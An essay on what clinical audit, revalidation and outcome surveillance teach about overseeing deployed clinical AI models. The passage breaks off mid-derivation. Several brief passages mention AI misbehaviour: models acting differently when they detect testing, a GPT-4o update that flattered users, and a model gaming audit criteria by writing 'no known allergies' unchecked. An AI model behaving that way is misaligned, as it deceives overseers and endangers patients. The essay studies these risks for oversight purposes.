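# What clinical audit and professional revalidation can and cannot teach about overseeing deployed AI models

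## How medicine keeps practising clinicians competent, and what a deployed model is

A doctor qualifies once and may then treat patients for forty years. Drugs and procedures change over that time, and so do a doctor's health and habits, so a health service that checked doctors only at the start would know little about most of its doctors. Medicine therefore also checks those who already practise. In the United Kingdom, the best-known checks are clinical audit and professional revalidation. The others are outcome surveillance, case review, supervision and incident reporting. The regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), backs all these checks and can take away a doctor's licence.

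AI models in clinical use raise a similar problem. A hospital may test a model before buying it, but then use it for months or years on patients who were not in the test, while its maker keeps changing it. Some physicians and legislators have proposed licensing clinical AI much as regulators license clinicians. How far medicine's checks on clinicians could apply to models depends on what each check involves and on how closely a model resembles a clinician.

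### Six checks on a practising clinician

Clinical audit compares a sample of the care patients actually received with explicit written criteria. Auditors use patient records to measure the gap between the two, clinicians change their practice, and a second measurement shows whether the gap has closed. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, distinguish this from research by saying that research aims to find the right thing to do, while audit checks that clinicians are doing it properly.

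Surveillance is the continuous statistical tracking of outcomes, such as deaths after an operation, to detect changes or outliers. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions national audits that do this for hospitals in England and Wales. HQIP's *What are outliers?* defines an "alert" as a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one, and an "alarm" as a result more than three away. Either flag starts an investigation but is not conclusive by itself.

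In case review, experts look back at an individual case and judge how clinicians handled it. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Mortality Case Record Review (NMCRR) programme resources* (2020) describe a method for hospital deaths in which trained clinicians read the record and write explicit comments on the quality of care, so that a second reviewer could reproduce the judgement. The College estimates that around 3–5% of deaths in acute hospitals are potentially preventable, so a reviewer who picked deaths at random would mostly read about patients whom better care could not have saved.

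Supervision puts a senior clinician in charge of a junior one's daily work. Under Scotland Deanery's *Clinical Supervisors*, which covers doctors and dentists in training there, trainees may do a task without direct supervision only when they are competent, and the supervisor remains accountable for the patient's care. Trainees receive feedback along the way. Severn Deanery's *GMC Accreditation*, which covers the same supervisory role in England, describes a review that feeds into the decision on whether the trainee moves up a stage.

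Revalidation periodically renews a practitioner's permission to practise, based on evidence that they are still fit to do so. The GMC's *Guidance for doctors* requires an appraisal every year, to which the doctor brings six kinds of information: continuing education, quality improvement work, significant events, feedback from patients, feedback from colleagues, and complaints and compliments. Usually every five years, a senior doctor called the responsible officer recommends to the GMC whether the appraised doctor should be revalidated. Doctors who do not take part could lose their licence.

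Incident reporting collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, and turns them into warnings and lessons for others. Staff across the National Health Service (NHS) record over 2.5 million patient safety events a year, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*, the national system for collecting them. NHS England's *Patient safety event data quarterly publication* covers anything unexpected or unintended that harmed a patient or could have, including things that should have happened but did not.

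Findings from one check are used in others. A surveillance alarm may lead to a review of individual cases, and a doctor's significant events and complaints come up again at the annual appraisal.

### Bristol and Shipman

Ivers and Foy date the UK's systematic, policy-driven framework for measuring clinical performance to a series of failures and scandals in the 1990s. Two cases had the most influence on what followed.

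The first was children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI). The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) found that between 30 and 35 more children under the age of one died there after open-heart surgery from 1991 to 1995 than would have been expected at a typical English unit. This statistical excess does not identify which children would have lived. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere. Some of the clinicians attributed this to a harder mix of cases, but the inquiry's experts found that case mix could not account for it.

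Clinicians at Bristol kept computerised records, sent annual returns to a national register, received national figures back and met regularly to discuss the results. By 1990 at the latest, they had figures showing that they did poorly compared with other centres. They were reassured by their results for 1990 itself, which proved to be an exception, and by the belief that a unit's results improve with experience. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive that year and kept collecting data and showing them to colleagues, but the surgery did not formally stop until 1995. The national advisory group for specialised services assumed that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons monitored quality, and the College assumed that the advisory group or the hospital did, but the BRI Inquiry concluded that "no one was doing it".

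So Bristol had something close to audit and even a crude form of surveillance, but nobody had a duty to act on bad results. The inquiry panel blamed the organisation more than individuals, though it criticised several by name. It noted that hospital consultants had no obligation to keep their skills up to date. Its nearly 200 recommendations included compulsory appraisal and revalidation, independent external surveillance of results, and national analysis of serious incidents. The panel also recommended that staff who reported such an incident within 48 hours be immune from disciplinary action.

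Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) working alone in Hyde, near Manchester, was convicted in January 2000 of murdering fifteen patients by injecting them with the opioid painkiller diamorphine. A public inquiry into his whole career, led by the judge Janet Smith, concluded that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998 and identified 218 of them, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry for *The Shipman Inquiry*.

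His patients liked him. *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007), the UK Government's response to the inquiry, mentions that he prescribed statins for heart disease before most doctors recognised this as good practice, so a clinical audit of his heart patients might well have made him look good. But an unusually high proportion of his patients died in the afternoon, when he made home visits, and nobody was analysing deaths by practice. A doctor from a neighbouring practice, who countersigned his cremation certificates, eventually noticed how many there were and raised the concern, but the authorities did not take it seriously. Two other colleagues saw him use diamorphine for a condition that did not call for it and did not report it. Serious action came only after he forged a victim's will.

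The GMC consulted on a revalidation scheme in 2000. The Shipman Inquiry judged that the GMC had then weakened its plans so much that they no longer gave any independent assurance that a doctor was fit to practise. In government market research from October 2005, most people believed that doctors already had periodic checks of this kind. A 2008 Act created the post of responsible officer, and revalidation began on 3 December 2012, according to *Revalidation and the Pearson Review*, a page from the UK Public Health Register.

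Sir Keith Pearson, who reviewed the scheme a few years later, warned against expecting revalidation to "catch another Shipman". The Royal College of Pathologists (2017) agreed. It said that reforms to death certification and the coroners' system would share that job, though one vital part, a corps of medical examiners to scrutinise deaths, did not yet exist. The legal framework is changing again. On 3 December 2026 the government opened the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), on a revised draft of the order that is to govern the GMC.

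The Bristol and Shipman cases showed that British medicine needs to detect both well-meaning clinicians whose results are poor and clinicians who do good work in plain view but harm patients out of sight. A check that detects the first kind well may be useless for the second.

### What a deployed model consists of

A hospital might use a language model to draft letters to GPs when patients go home. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn one text into another. During training, the company that makes the model, called the developer, adjusts the parameters using a huge quantity of examples and feedback until the output is good enough. The fixed set of parameters that results is called a model version. The same product name may refer to one version in March and another in April.

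The deployed model that writes discharge letters consists of the parameters and everything the hospital, as the deployer, adds to them. The hospital adds system instructions, a standing text that the software places in front of every request ("write for a GP, list all changes to medication, do not speculate about diagnosis"). It may connect tools, which are other programs the model can call, such as one that checks drug interactions. It also supplies retrieved data, which are documents the software looks up and inserts into the request, here the patient's notes and perhaps a local prescribing guideline. Two hospitals that rent the same version can therefore run quite different deployed models, and one with an out-of-date guideline in its database may get out-of-date advice from a new model.

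The same request does not always bring the same answer. A language model writes in small pieces of text known as tokens. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token that could come next, and the software commonly turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. At a low value, the top-scoring token is picked nearly every time, and a higher value gives more varied output. Most of the differences are in wording, but some change the content. Suppose a model writing a letter from one particular set of notes leaves out a drug allergy in 2% of its attempts. Someone who checks a single letter will almost certainly see a correct one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once, they would need to check about 150 attempts at the same letter.

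The developer also loads identical copies of one version's parameters onto many machines, which run thousands of conversations at the same time. Information from one conversation stays there unless the software stores it and feeds it back in later, or the developer uses it in further training. Within a version, the parameters usually do not change, however many letters the model writes.

Changes to a deployed model come from outside it, from either the developer or the deployer. The developer may replace the version, retire an old one or alter the filters around the model. The deployer may reword the instructions, connect a new tool or refresh the database. Any of these changes can take effect within a day, and the hospital may learn of the developer's changes late or from a brief notice. Some developers let customers stay on a dated version, though usually only for a limited time.

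### What the checks assume about the practitioner

Medicine designed its checks for people, and they depend on assumptions about people that nobody had reason to write down. Five of these assumptions matter most. For each check, one can ask which of them it depends on and whether they hold for a model.

1. *The practitioner is one continuing individual.* Last year's record is evidence about this year's doctor because it is the same doctor. GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation* builds on this: the portfolio carries the doctor's GMC number and lists every organisation where the doctor has worked since the last appraisal. For a model somebody first has to decide what the individual is. It could be the product name, the version, or the whole deployed arrangement in one hospital.

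2. *Somebody can hold the practitioner to account.* A doctor makes a statement of probity, must carry insurance or indemnity, and can lose a livelihood. A model has no licence or income of its own. The developer, the deployer and the clinician who signs the letter all have something to lose, and the question is which of them answers for what.

3. *The practitioner changes slowly.* Annual appraisal and a five-year cycle make sense if evidence stays good for a year or more. A deployed model can change overnight. Between updates, on the other hand, its parameters are steadier than any person.

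4. *The practitioner's errors are largely independent of colleagues' errors.* This is what gives a second opinion its value. If two doctors each miss a given sign in 5% of cases, and do so independently, both miss it in 0.25%. In general the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the chance that either one does and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is already about 2.6%, ten times as high, and at 1 the second opinion adds nothing. Comparison between hospitals leans on the same assumption in another way, since a fault that every hospital shares makes none of them an outlier.

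5. *The practitioner works the same way unobserved.* A supervisor watches some of a trainee's work and infers the rest. With models the worry goes by the name of evaluation awareness: a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and this may change how it behaves.

People do not meet these assumptions perfectly either. Shipman worked alone, and the system let him certify the deaths he had caused. In Bristol a whole unit shared the same optimism about its learning curve, so its members' errors were correlated. Medicine tolerates such exceptions because it assumes they are uncommon, or because another check may catch them.

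Ivers and Foy point out that audit with feedback assumes that professionals will try to close a gap between desired and actual performance once they know about it. With a model, the developer or deployer would have to make that effort.

In some ways, though, a deployed model is easier to inspect than a doctor. Software can log every input, retrieved document, tool call and answer, whereas a doctor's notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down. How complete the log is depends on what the deployer decides to store and what privacy rules allow.

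A reviewer can also replay a model's case, whereas a surgeon cannot repeat an operation on the same child with one decision changed. A hospital can run the same notes through the same version of the model a hundred times, or change one line and see whether the output changes. An exact replay needs the original version, instructions and retrieved documents, as well as the same random draws, and small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can still alter the result. The hospital can no longer replay the case once the developer has retired that version.

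A correction to a deployed model can also reach every copy. Retraining a surgeon improves only that surgeon, but when a developer fixes a fault and moves all its customers to the new version, every hospital gets the fix at about the same time, along with whatever else the developer changed.

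## Clinical audit of sampled work against a written standard

A hospital whose model drafts discharge letters could audit them much as it audits letters written by junior doctors. The cycle has six steps.

1. *Choose criteria.* The audit team writes down what a good letter must contain, such as every medicine stopped during the stay and the reason, and decides what share of letters should comply, say 95%. Two auditors should reach the same verdict on the same letter, so "the letter is clear" will not do.
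2. *Draw a sample.* The team picks letters at random from a set period, so that nobody can choose flattering ones.
3. *Measure.* An auditor checks each letter against the patient's notes and counts how many comply.
4. *Feed back.* The team shows the results to the people who wrote the letters, usually beside a target or their colleagues' results.
5. *Change.* The writers or the hospital alter something, perhaps a template or a training session.
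6. *Measure again.* The team applies the same criteria to a fresh sample.

Ivers and Foy note that established audit programmes put a lot of effort into collecting accurate data and sometimes neglect the steps that follow. An audit that only measures care does not change it, which is roughly what happened at Bristol.

Auditors need only a record of the work to choose criteria, sample and measure, and a model can leave a fuller record than a doctor does. Feedback works by persuading a person to behave differently, so the evidence about feedback is about people.

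### How much feedback changes what clinicians do

The largest collection of that evidence is *Audit and feedback* (2026), a systematic review by Noah Ivers and colleagues, published by the health research organisation Cochrane. It covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the studies, and the most common topics were prescribing and ordering tests.

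In 177 of the studies, researchers compared audit and feedback with a control group and counted how often clinicians followed the recommended practice. The median absolute improvement was 2.7 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6. If 70% of patients would otherwise have received the right drug, a typical audit would raise that to about 73%. Around a quarter of the results showed no gain. The mean improvement, weighted by effective sample size, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). A few very large gains can raise a mean without moving a median, so a hospital planning an ordinary audit should probably expect a gain closer to the median. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate, and 39% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

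Audits tend to produce large gains where practice was poor and the audit was combined with other measures. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 hospitals in rural China, where doctors were giving antibiotics to most children with colds and similar infections. At monthly meetings, the heaviest prescribers had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Doctors also received training, and parents received some education. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 82% to 40% in six months, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in the comparison hospitals. In a trial with 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, quarterly reports and other support cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%, but did not improve diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do.

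Cochrane's reviewers also looked for features associated with larger effects. Feedback was more effective when it concerned the individual clinician rather than the team, and when it compared that clinician with top performers or a benchmark rather than with the average. It was also more effective when it involved a local champion the recipient already knew, when it included discussion as well as a written report, and when it gave the recipient an action plan. Most of these findings come from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials may explain some of them.

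Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. The usual theory predicts the opposite, because clinicians should find a recurring gap harder to ignore than a single report, and standard advice to audit designers still recommends regular feedback. Recipients may tire of the reports, or researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for more stubborn problems, in which case the repetition did no harm. A comparison between trials cannot show which explanation is right.

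Ivers and Foy list three common replies from clinicians who receive poor results: their patients are unusual, the figures are not good enough to judge by, and they cannot see how to improve. Some of the Bristol clinicians gave the first reply. Sometimes the clinician is right, because audit data often miss real differences between patients. This is another reason feedback needs to involve someone the recipient trusts.

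### Feedback when a model did the work

Measuring the quality of a model's letters does not in itself improve later ones. The feedback has to go to the deployer, who can edit the instructions, or to the developer, who can retrain the model. A hospital may still have to persuade a software company with many other customers to deal promptly with allergies missing from the hospital's letters. A trusted contact and a specific plan may well help, although the Cochrane trials tested feedback to health professionals, not companies.

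Once somebody does act, the fix can be far more complete than any in the Cochrane trials. If the hospital tells the model to "always state whether the patient has drug allergies", the instruction applies to every letter from then on, and nobody has to remember it. If the model follows it reliably, compliance may rise from 92% to nearly 100% in an afternoon.

The same property makes the fix risky. The model computes each token's probability from all the preceding text, so a new sentence in the instructions can affect any part of any letter, including parts that had been fine. Retraining changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks.

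*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes what amounts to an audit cycle on notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The researchers work at Tortus AI, which sells such software. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked sentences that nothing in the transcript supported as hallucinations, and relevant statements missing from the note as omissions. An error was "major" if it could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The team then changed the prompt or the workflow and measured again, in 18 experiments with 25 notes each.

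One new prompt gave the model a detailed style guide, including an instruction to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Compared with an earlier structured prompt, it cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Compared with the original baseline prompt, however, it reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, mostly minor ones. Another change, which seemed just as sensible before testing, had the model first extract the facts from the transcript and then write the note from them. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, and the team dropped the idea. With so few notes, chance could easily explain the fall from 4 to 1 but is very unlikely to explain the rise from 4 to 25.

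Asgari and colleagues caught their bad change before any patient was involved, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caught one only after release. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns a programming assistant, not a clinical product, but many deployers give similar instructions. The model had become wordy, so Anthropic told it to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and the change went live on 16 April 2026. Anthropic was already investigating user complaints, and as part of that work its engineers removed lines from the instructions and used a broader set of tests to see what each line did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

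Two other changes had gone out in March, each affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback. It has since promised to run a broad suite of tests for every change to the assistant's instructions. A hospital that audits a model should similarly retest it after each fix against all the hospital's own criteria, including those on which the model had done well.

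### How many letters to read

Suppose the hospital draws 400 letters at random and 368 of them, or 92%, comply. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here comes to 2.7 points either way. The margin hardly depends on how many letters the model has written in total, so 400 are about as informative for a million letters as for ten thousand. If all 400 came from the same version with the same instructions, they also describe a single practitioner. An audit of 20 letters by one junior doctor would have a margin of roughly 12 points at the same level of compliance. Individual results make the most persuasive feedback, but with human clinicians they are usually based on small numbers.

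A random sample of 400 letters is too small to assess small groups of patients reliably. If 0.5% of all letters are about people on dialysis, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.995^400, or about 13%. On average it will contain two, which is too few to support a conclusion. To get 100 dialysis letters by chance, the auditors would have to read about 20,000 letters. They can instead draw 100 from the dialysis unit and report them separately, but only if somebody has thought beforehand to check dialysis patients as a group.

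Auditing 400 letters before a fix and 400 different ones after it gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points on the difference. That is too wide to reliably confirm a gain of 2.7 points, the median in the Cochrane review.

With a model, the hospital can measure the change more precisely by replaying the same 400 sets of patient notes under the old and the new instructions. Say the new instructions correct 15 of the 32 faulty letters and spoil 4 that were right. The net gain is 11 letters, or 2.75 points, and the margin of error shrinks to about 2.1 points, because the 381 letters whose verdict stayed the same no longer add noise. The auditors can also read the four spoiled letters to find out what went wrong. Some verdicts will have changed only because the model draws its tokens at random, so the doubtful cases are worth running several times.

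### Auditing shared capabilities

Hospitals may soon use one language model for dozens of tasks. Auditing each task separately would be expensive and could miss faults that the tasks share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring a model's capabilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting data, across all the tasks that use them.

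Kellogg and colleagues begin their argument with older medical AI models, each trained for one task on data from a particular population. Such a model's performance will decline as patients and practice change, so hospitals reasonably watched for that decline. Developers did not train general language models for any specific clinical task or population, so Kellogg and colleagues think hospitals cannot assume the same steady decline. They expect performance to vary for other reasons, including the wording of the prompt, outdated knowledge and the setting in which people use the model. Tasks that rely on the same capability in the same model are likely to share its weaknesses.

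They illustrate this with an imagined hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, to write up clinic visits from recordings and to draft discharge instructions for patients. In each task, staff occasionally report missing information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the model drops information once the input exceeds a certain length. Adding a step that shortens the input fixes the problem in all three tasks.

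Pooling audits across tasks makes it easier to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose serious omissions normally occur in 0.5% of documents, so that 400 documents should contain about 2, and an audit of one task finds 5. A count that high would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and a busy team might dismiss it. If all three tasks show 5, the total is 15 where 6 were expected, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 700 audits.

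So far this is a proposal with an invented example. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for raising an alarm. Staff cannot check everything by hand, so much of the screening would fall to other models acting as graders, which themselves need checking. For very high-risk uses, they still expect to need human oversight and separate monitoring of the task. They say less about one drawback of pooling. If the fault lies in one department's outdated guideline and not in the model, pooling will dilute that department's errors among everyone else's. A hospital would do best to record the task, the model version and the capability for each audited document, so that it can group the results either way.

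### When the measure becomes a target

People who know how they will be measured may improve the numbers without improving the work. Ivers and Foy cite research in which feedback led some endoscopists to game their targets. A less deliberate form of this problem is tunnel vision, in which clinicians focus on what the audit measures and neglect things that matter more.

The largest British example of this is the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the NHS introduced in April 2004 to pay general practices for meeting quality indicators. It began with more than 150 indicators, which accounted for 20–25% of practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded quality with what earlier trends would have predicted. One year after an incentive began, the median indicator was 6.1 points above the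 prediction, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. One year after the NHS withdrew an incentive, the median indicator was 10.7 points below the prediction, and after three years it was 12.8 points below.

Scotland dropped the QOF altogether in 2016 while England kept it, so researchers could compare the two. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that after three years, Scottish practices had fallen 40.2 points relative to English ones on recording a care plan for people with serious mental illness, which a GP could do by ticking a box. It found no significant difference for flu vaccination or for drugs that prevent clots in heart disease.

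Some GPs had probably been ticking boxes without planning any care, but the figures would also fit GPs who kept planning care and stopped recording it, or who stopped doing both. Scotland's score for blood pressure control also fell, by 12.7 to 18.5 points relative to England depending on the patients' condition. Patients counted as controlled only if they had a recent reading on record, so fewer readings would lower the score even if nobody's blood pressure had changed. But measuring blood pressure less often is itself worse care for people with heart disease.

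For a model, the danger is greatest when the developer uses audit scores in training, because training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction raises the score. Suppose auditors give credit for any letter with a line about allergies. A model that writes "no known allergies" whenever the notes do not mention any will score as well as one that checks properly, but its letter will be more dangerous than one with no such line. A GP who ticks a box for a nonexistent care plan at least knows there is no plan. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after training based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings had helped make the model flatter them.

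Editing prompts can have the same effect to a lesser degree. If a team keeps rewording its instructions until the model does well on the same 25 consultations, the instructions may suit those consultations and few others.

The hospital can keep a model's test secret, a defence that would be unfair to use on a doctor. It can hold back a set of cases that the developer never sees and use them only for measurement. But a developer usually needs to see a failure to fix it, and once the hospital has handed over a case, it can no longer trust the model's score on that case. So the hospital needs a steady supply of new cases. It should also count the opposite error, which in this example is a false statement about allergies rather than a missing one. Ivers and Foy call such checks balance measures and say that audits of clinicians rarely include them.

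### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have already learned the risk of relying on a vendor's figures. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model was a statistical formula for this one task, not a language model. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own patients.

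Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays, as they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

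Part of the gap came from the choice of criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests of the model.

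Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its alert threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients with sepsis or send its staff too many alerts.

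Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months the software calculated scores for real patients without showing them to clinicians. There is no real equivalent of this kind of trial for a new doctor. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The model and the patients were the same each time, so an auditor who wanted a good result could have got one by choosing the definition after seeing the results.

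Despite better evidence, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 were using the second, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues. Alon Bergman, who has proposed licensing clinical AI, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the lesson of the Epic model is to treat local validation as "nonnegotiable".

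Many hospitals now do at least some checking of their AI models. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported from the same survey that 82% of those hospitals had checked a model for accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored one after putting it into use. Fewer did so for all or most of their models.

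Hospitals auditing AI tools may soon have less information from vendors to start from. Under a US rule finalised in late 2023, makers of certified health record software had to disclose 31 facts about how each AI tool was built, tested and maintained. The health department proposed scaling back this requirement in January 2026, and the change was still a proposal when The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) appeared in August. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the department's outline of the proposal, describes it as removing the "model card" requirements entirely. A hospital could still audit a model's results on its own patients, but might not know which patients the vendor had trained it on.

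## Watching outcomes continuously for signs of change

Surveillance adds up results as they arrive, so it can detect that a model got worse in April, which an audit in March cannot do. England's hospital regulator has monitored deaths this way since 2007. It is hard to tell a real change from a run of bad luck or sicker patients.

### Funnel plots

A funnel plot compares many hospitals over the same period. Each hospital is a dot. Its position from left to right shows how many cases it had, and its height shows what share of them went badly. A horizontal line marks the standard, often the national average, and curved lines on either side mark how far chance alone would usually move a hospital of that size:

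p ± k × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the standard, n is the number of cases and k is usually 2 or 3. If 1% of patients die nationally and k is 3, the upper limit is about 2.5% for a hospital with 400 operations and 1.3% for one with 10,000. A death rate of 2% would therefore be within the limit at the small hospital but well above it at the large one.

Some hospitals will always fall outside the limits by chance. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) plotted the yearly change in infections with the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA at 168 NHS trusts, which run hospitals. Sixteen trusts fell outside limits that should contain 95% of them. Chance alone would have put about eight there, so perhaps half of the sixteen had done nothing unusual.

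Hospitals also differ in ways the data do not capture, so statisticians widen the limits. The funnel then stops narrowing at high volumes, according to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. Without the wider limits, a model with a million cases would count as an outlier at 1.03% against a standard of 1%, a difference few hospitals would think worth investigating.

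Analysts can draw a funnel plot only after a period's data are in. If a unit's results worsen sharply in November, that year's point on the plot averages them with ten good months, which obscures much of the decline.

### The risk-adjusted CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, first used in factories, is updated after every case. Steiner, Cook and colleagues adapted it to surgery in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) by giving each patient an individual expected risk. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre. They used the first two years of data to estimate each patient's chance of dying within 30 days, based on a standard score that combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

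Let p be the expected probability of failure (here, death) for one patient, and R the odds ratio that the hospital wants to detect. With R = 2 the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, which for rare events is almost the same as a doubling of the probability. Each case adds

ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) for a failure, or

ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) for a success.

Each score compares how likely the result would be if the odds of failure had risen by a factor of R with how likely it would be if they had not changed. Failures raise the sum and successes lower it. In the heart surgery data, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group added 0.67 and a survival subtracted 0.024. For a much sicker patient, a death added only 0.26 and a survival subtracted 0.43.

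The sum never falls below zero, so a surgeon cannot build up credit over several good years that hides a later decline. The chart signals when the sum reaches a threshold, h. Steiner and colleagues calculated that with h = 4.5, a false alarm would occur about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years at that centre. A real doubling of the odds would take 215 patients to detect on average.

Adjusting for patients' risk changed the conclusions about some surgeons. The trainees' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. But they had lower-risk patients, and when an operation went badly wrong, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record. The adjusted charts showed that the trainees were performing as expected, and so was an experienced surgeon whose unadjusted chart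 had signalled poor results in late 1994.

The risk score deliberately left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries because both depend on the surgeon's own judgement. A surgeon who overstated them, knowingly or not, would seem to have better results than expected. Clinical AI could bring this problem back if a hospital calculates expected risk from notes that a model helped to write. A new version of the model that lists more diagnoses would then make the hospital's results look better.

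Steiner and colleagues wanted an independent clinician to review the deaths that led to each signal, because the cause might be an unrecorded risk or poor care after the operation.

### Bristol and Shipman on a chart

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the CUSUM to old records. At Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out, about four years before the surgery formally stopped. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

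Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, stress that the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on deaths among each GP's patients. Even that alarm would have come after Shipman had killed about 64 people.

Monitoring that caught Shipman would also have raised false alarms about other doctors. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, using a threshold with an estimated 97% chance of catching a large rise in mortality and a 5% false-alarm rate. Thirty-three doctors crossed it, including Shipman. The likely explanations for most of the others were poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices. Twelve doctors crossed a stricter threshold, and the 11 besides Shipman had many patients who died in care homes. In the same proportions, of the roughly 27,000 GPs in England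 and Wales at the time, about 320 would have come under suspicion at the stricter threshold and 880 at the looser one.

The regulator's scheme for hospitals shows that people can manage alarms on this scale. It covered around 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 trusts, or nearly 200,000 possible charts. The threshold was strict enough to produce only about 30 alerts a quarter. The 2012 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues reports 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, including some from a separate system at Imperial College London. Staff checked for quirks in record-keeping and case mix, then set aside about half of the alerts and took up 42 with the trusts. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

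Both systems had been raising alerts about Mid Staffordshire, a trust in the English Midlands, since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. Unlike Bristol, it had an outside regulator responsible for investigating. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality and a long list of organisational failures.

### The same chart for a surgeon and a model

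Suppose every case has a 1% chance of failure, and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds. A failure adds ln(2/1.01) = 0.683 and a success subtracts 0.00995. While nothing changes, the sum tends to fall by 0.00302 per case. If the odds double, the failure rate becomes 1.98% and the sum tends to rise by 0.00378 per case. An approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald then gives the average waits:

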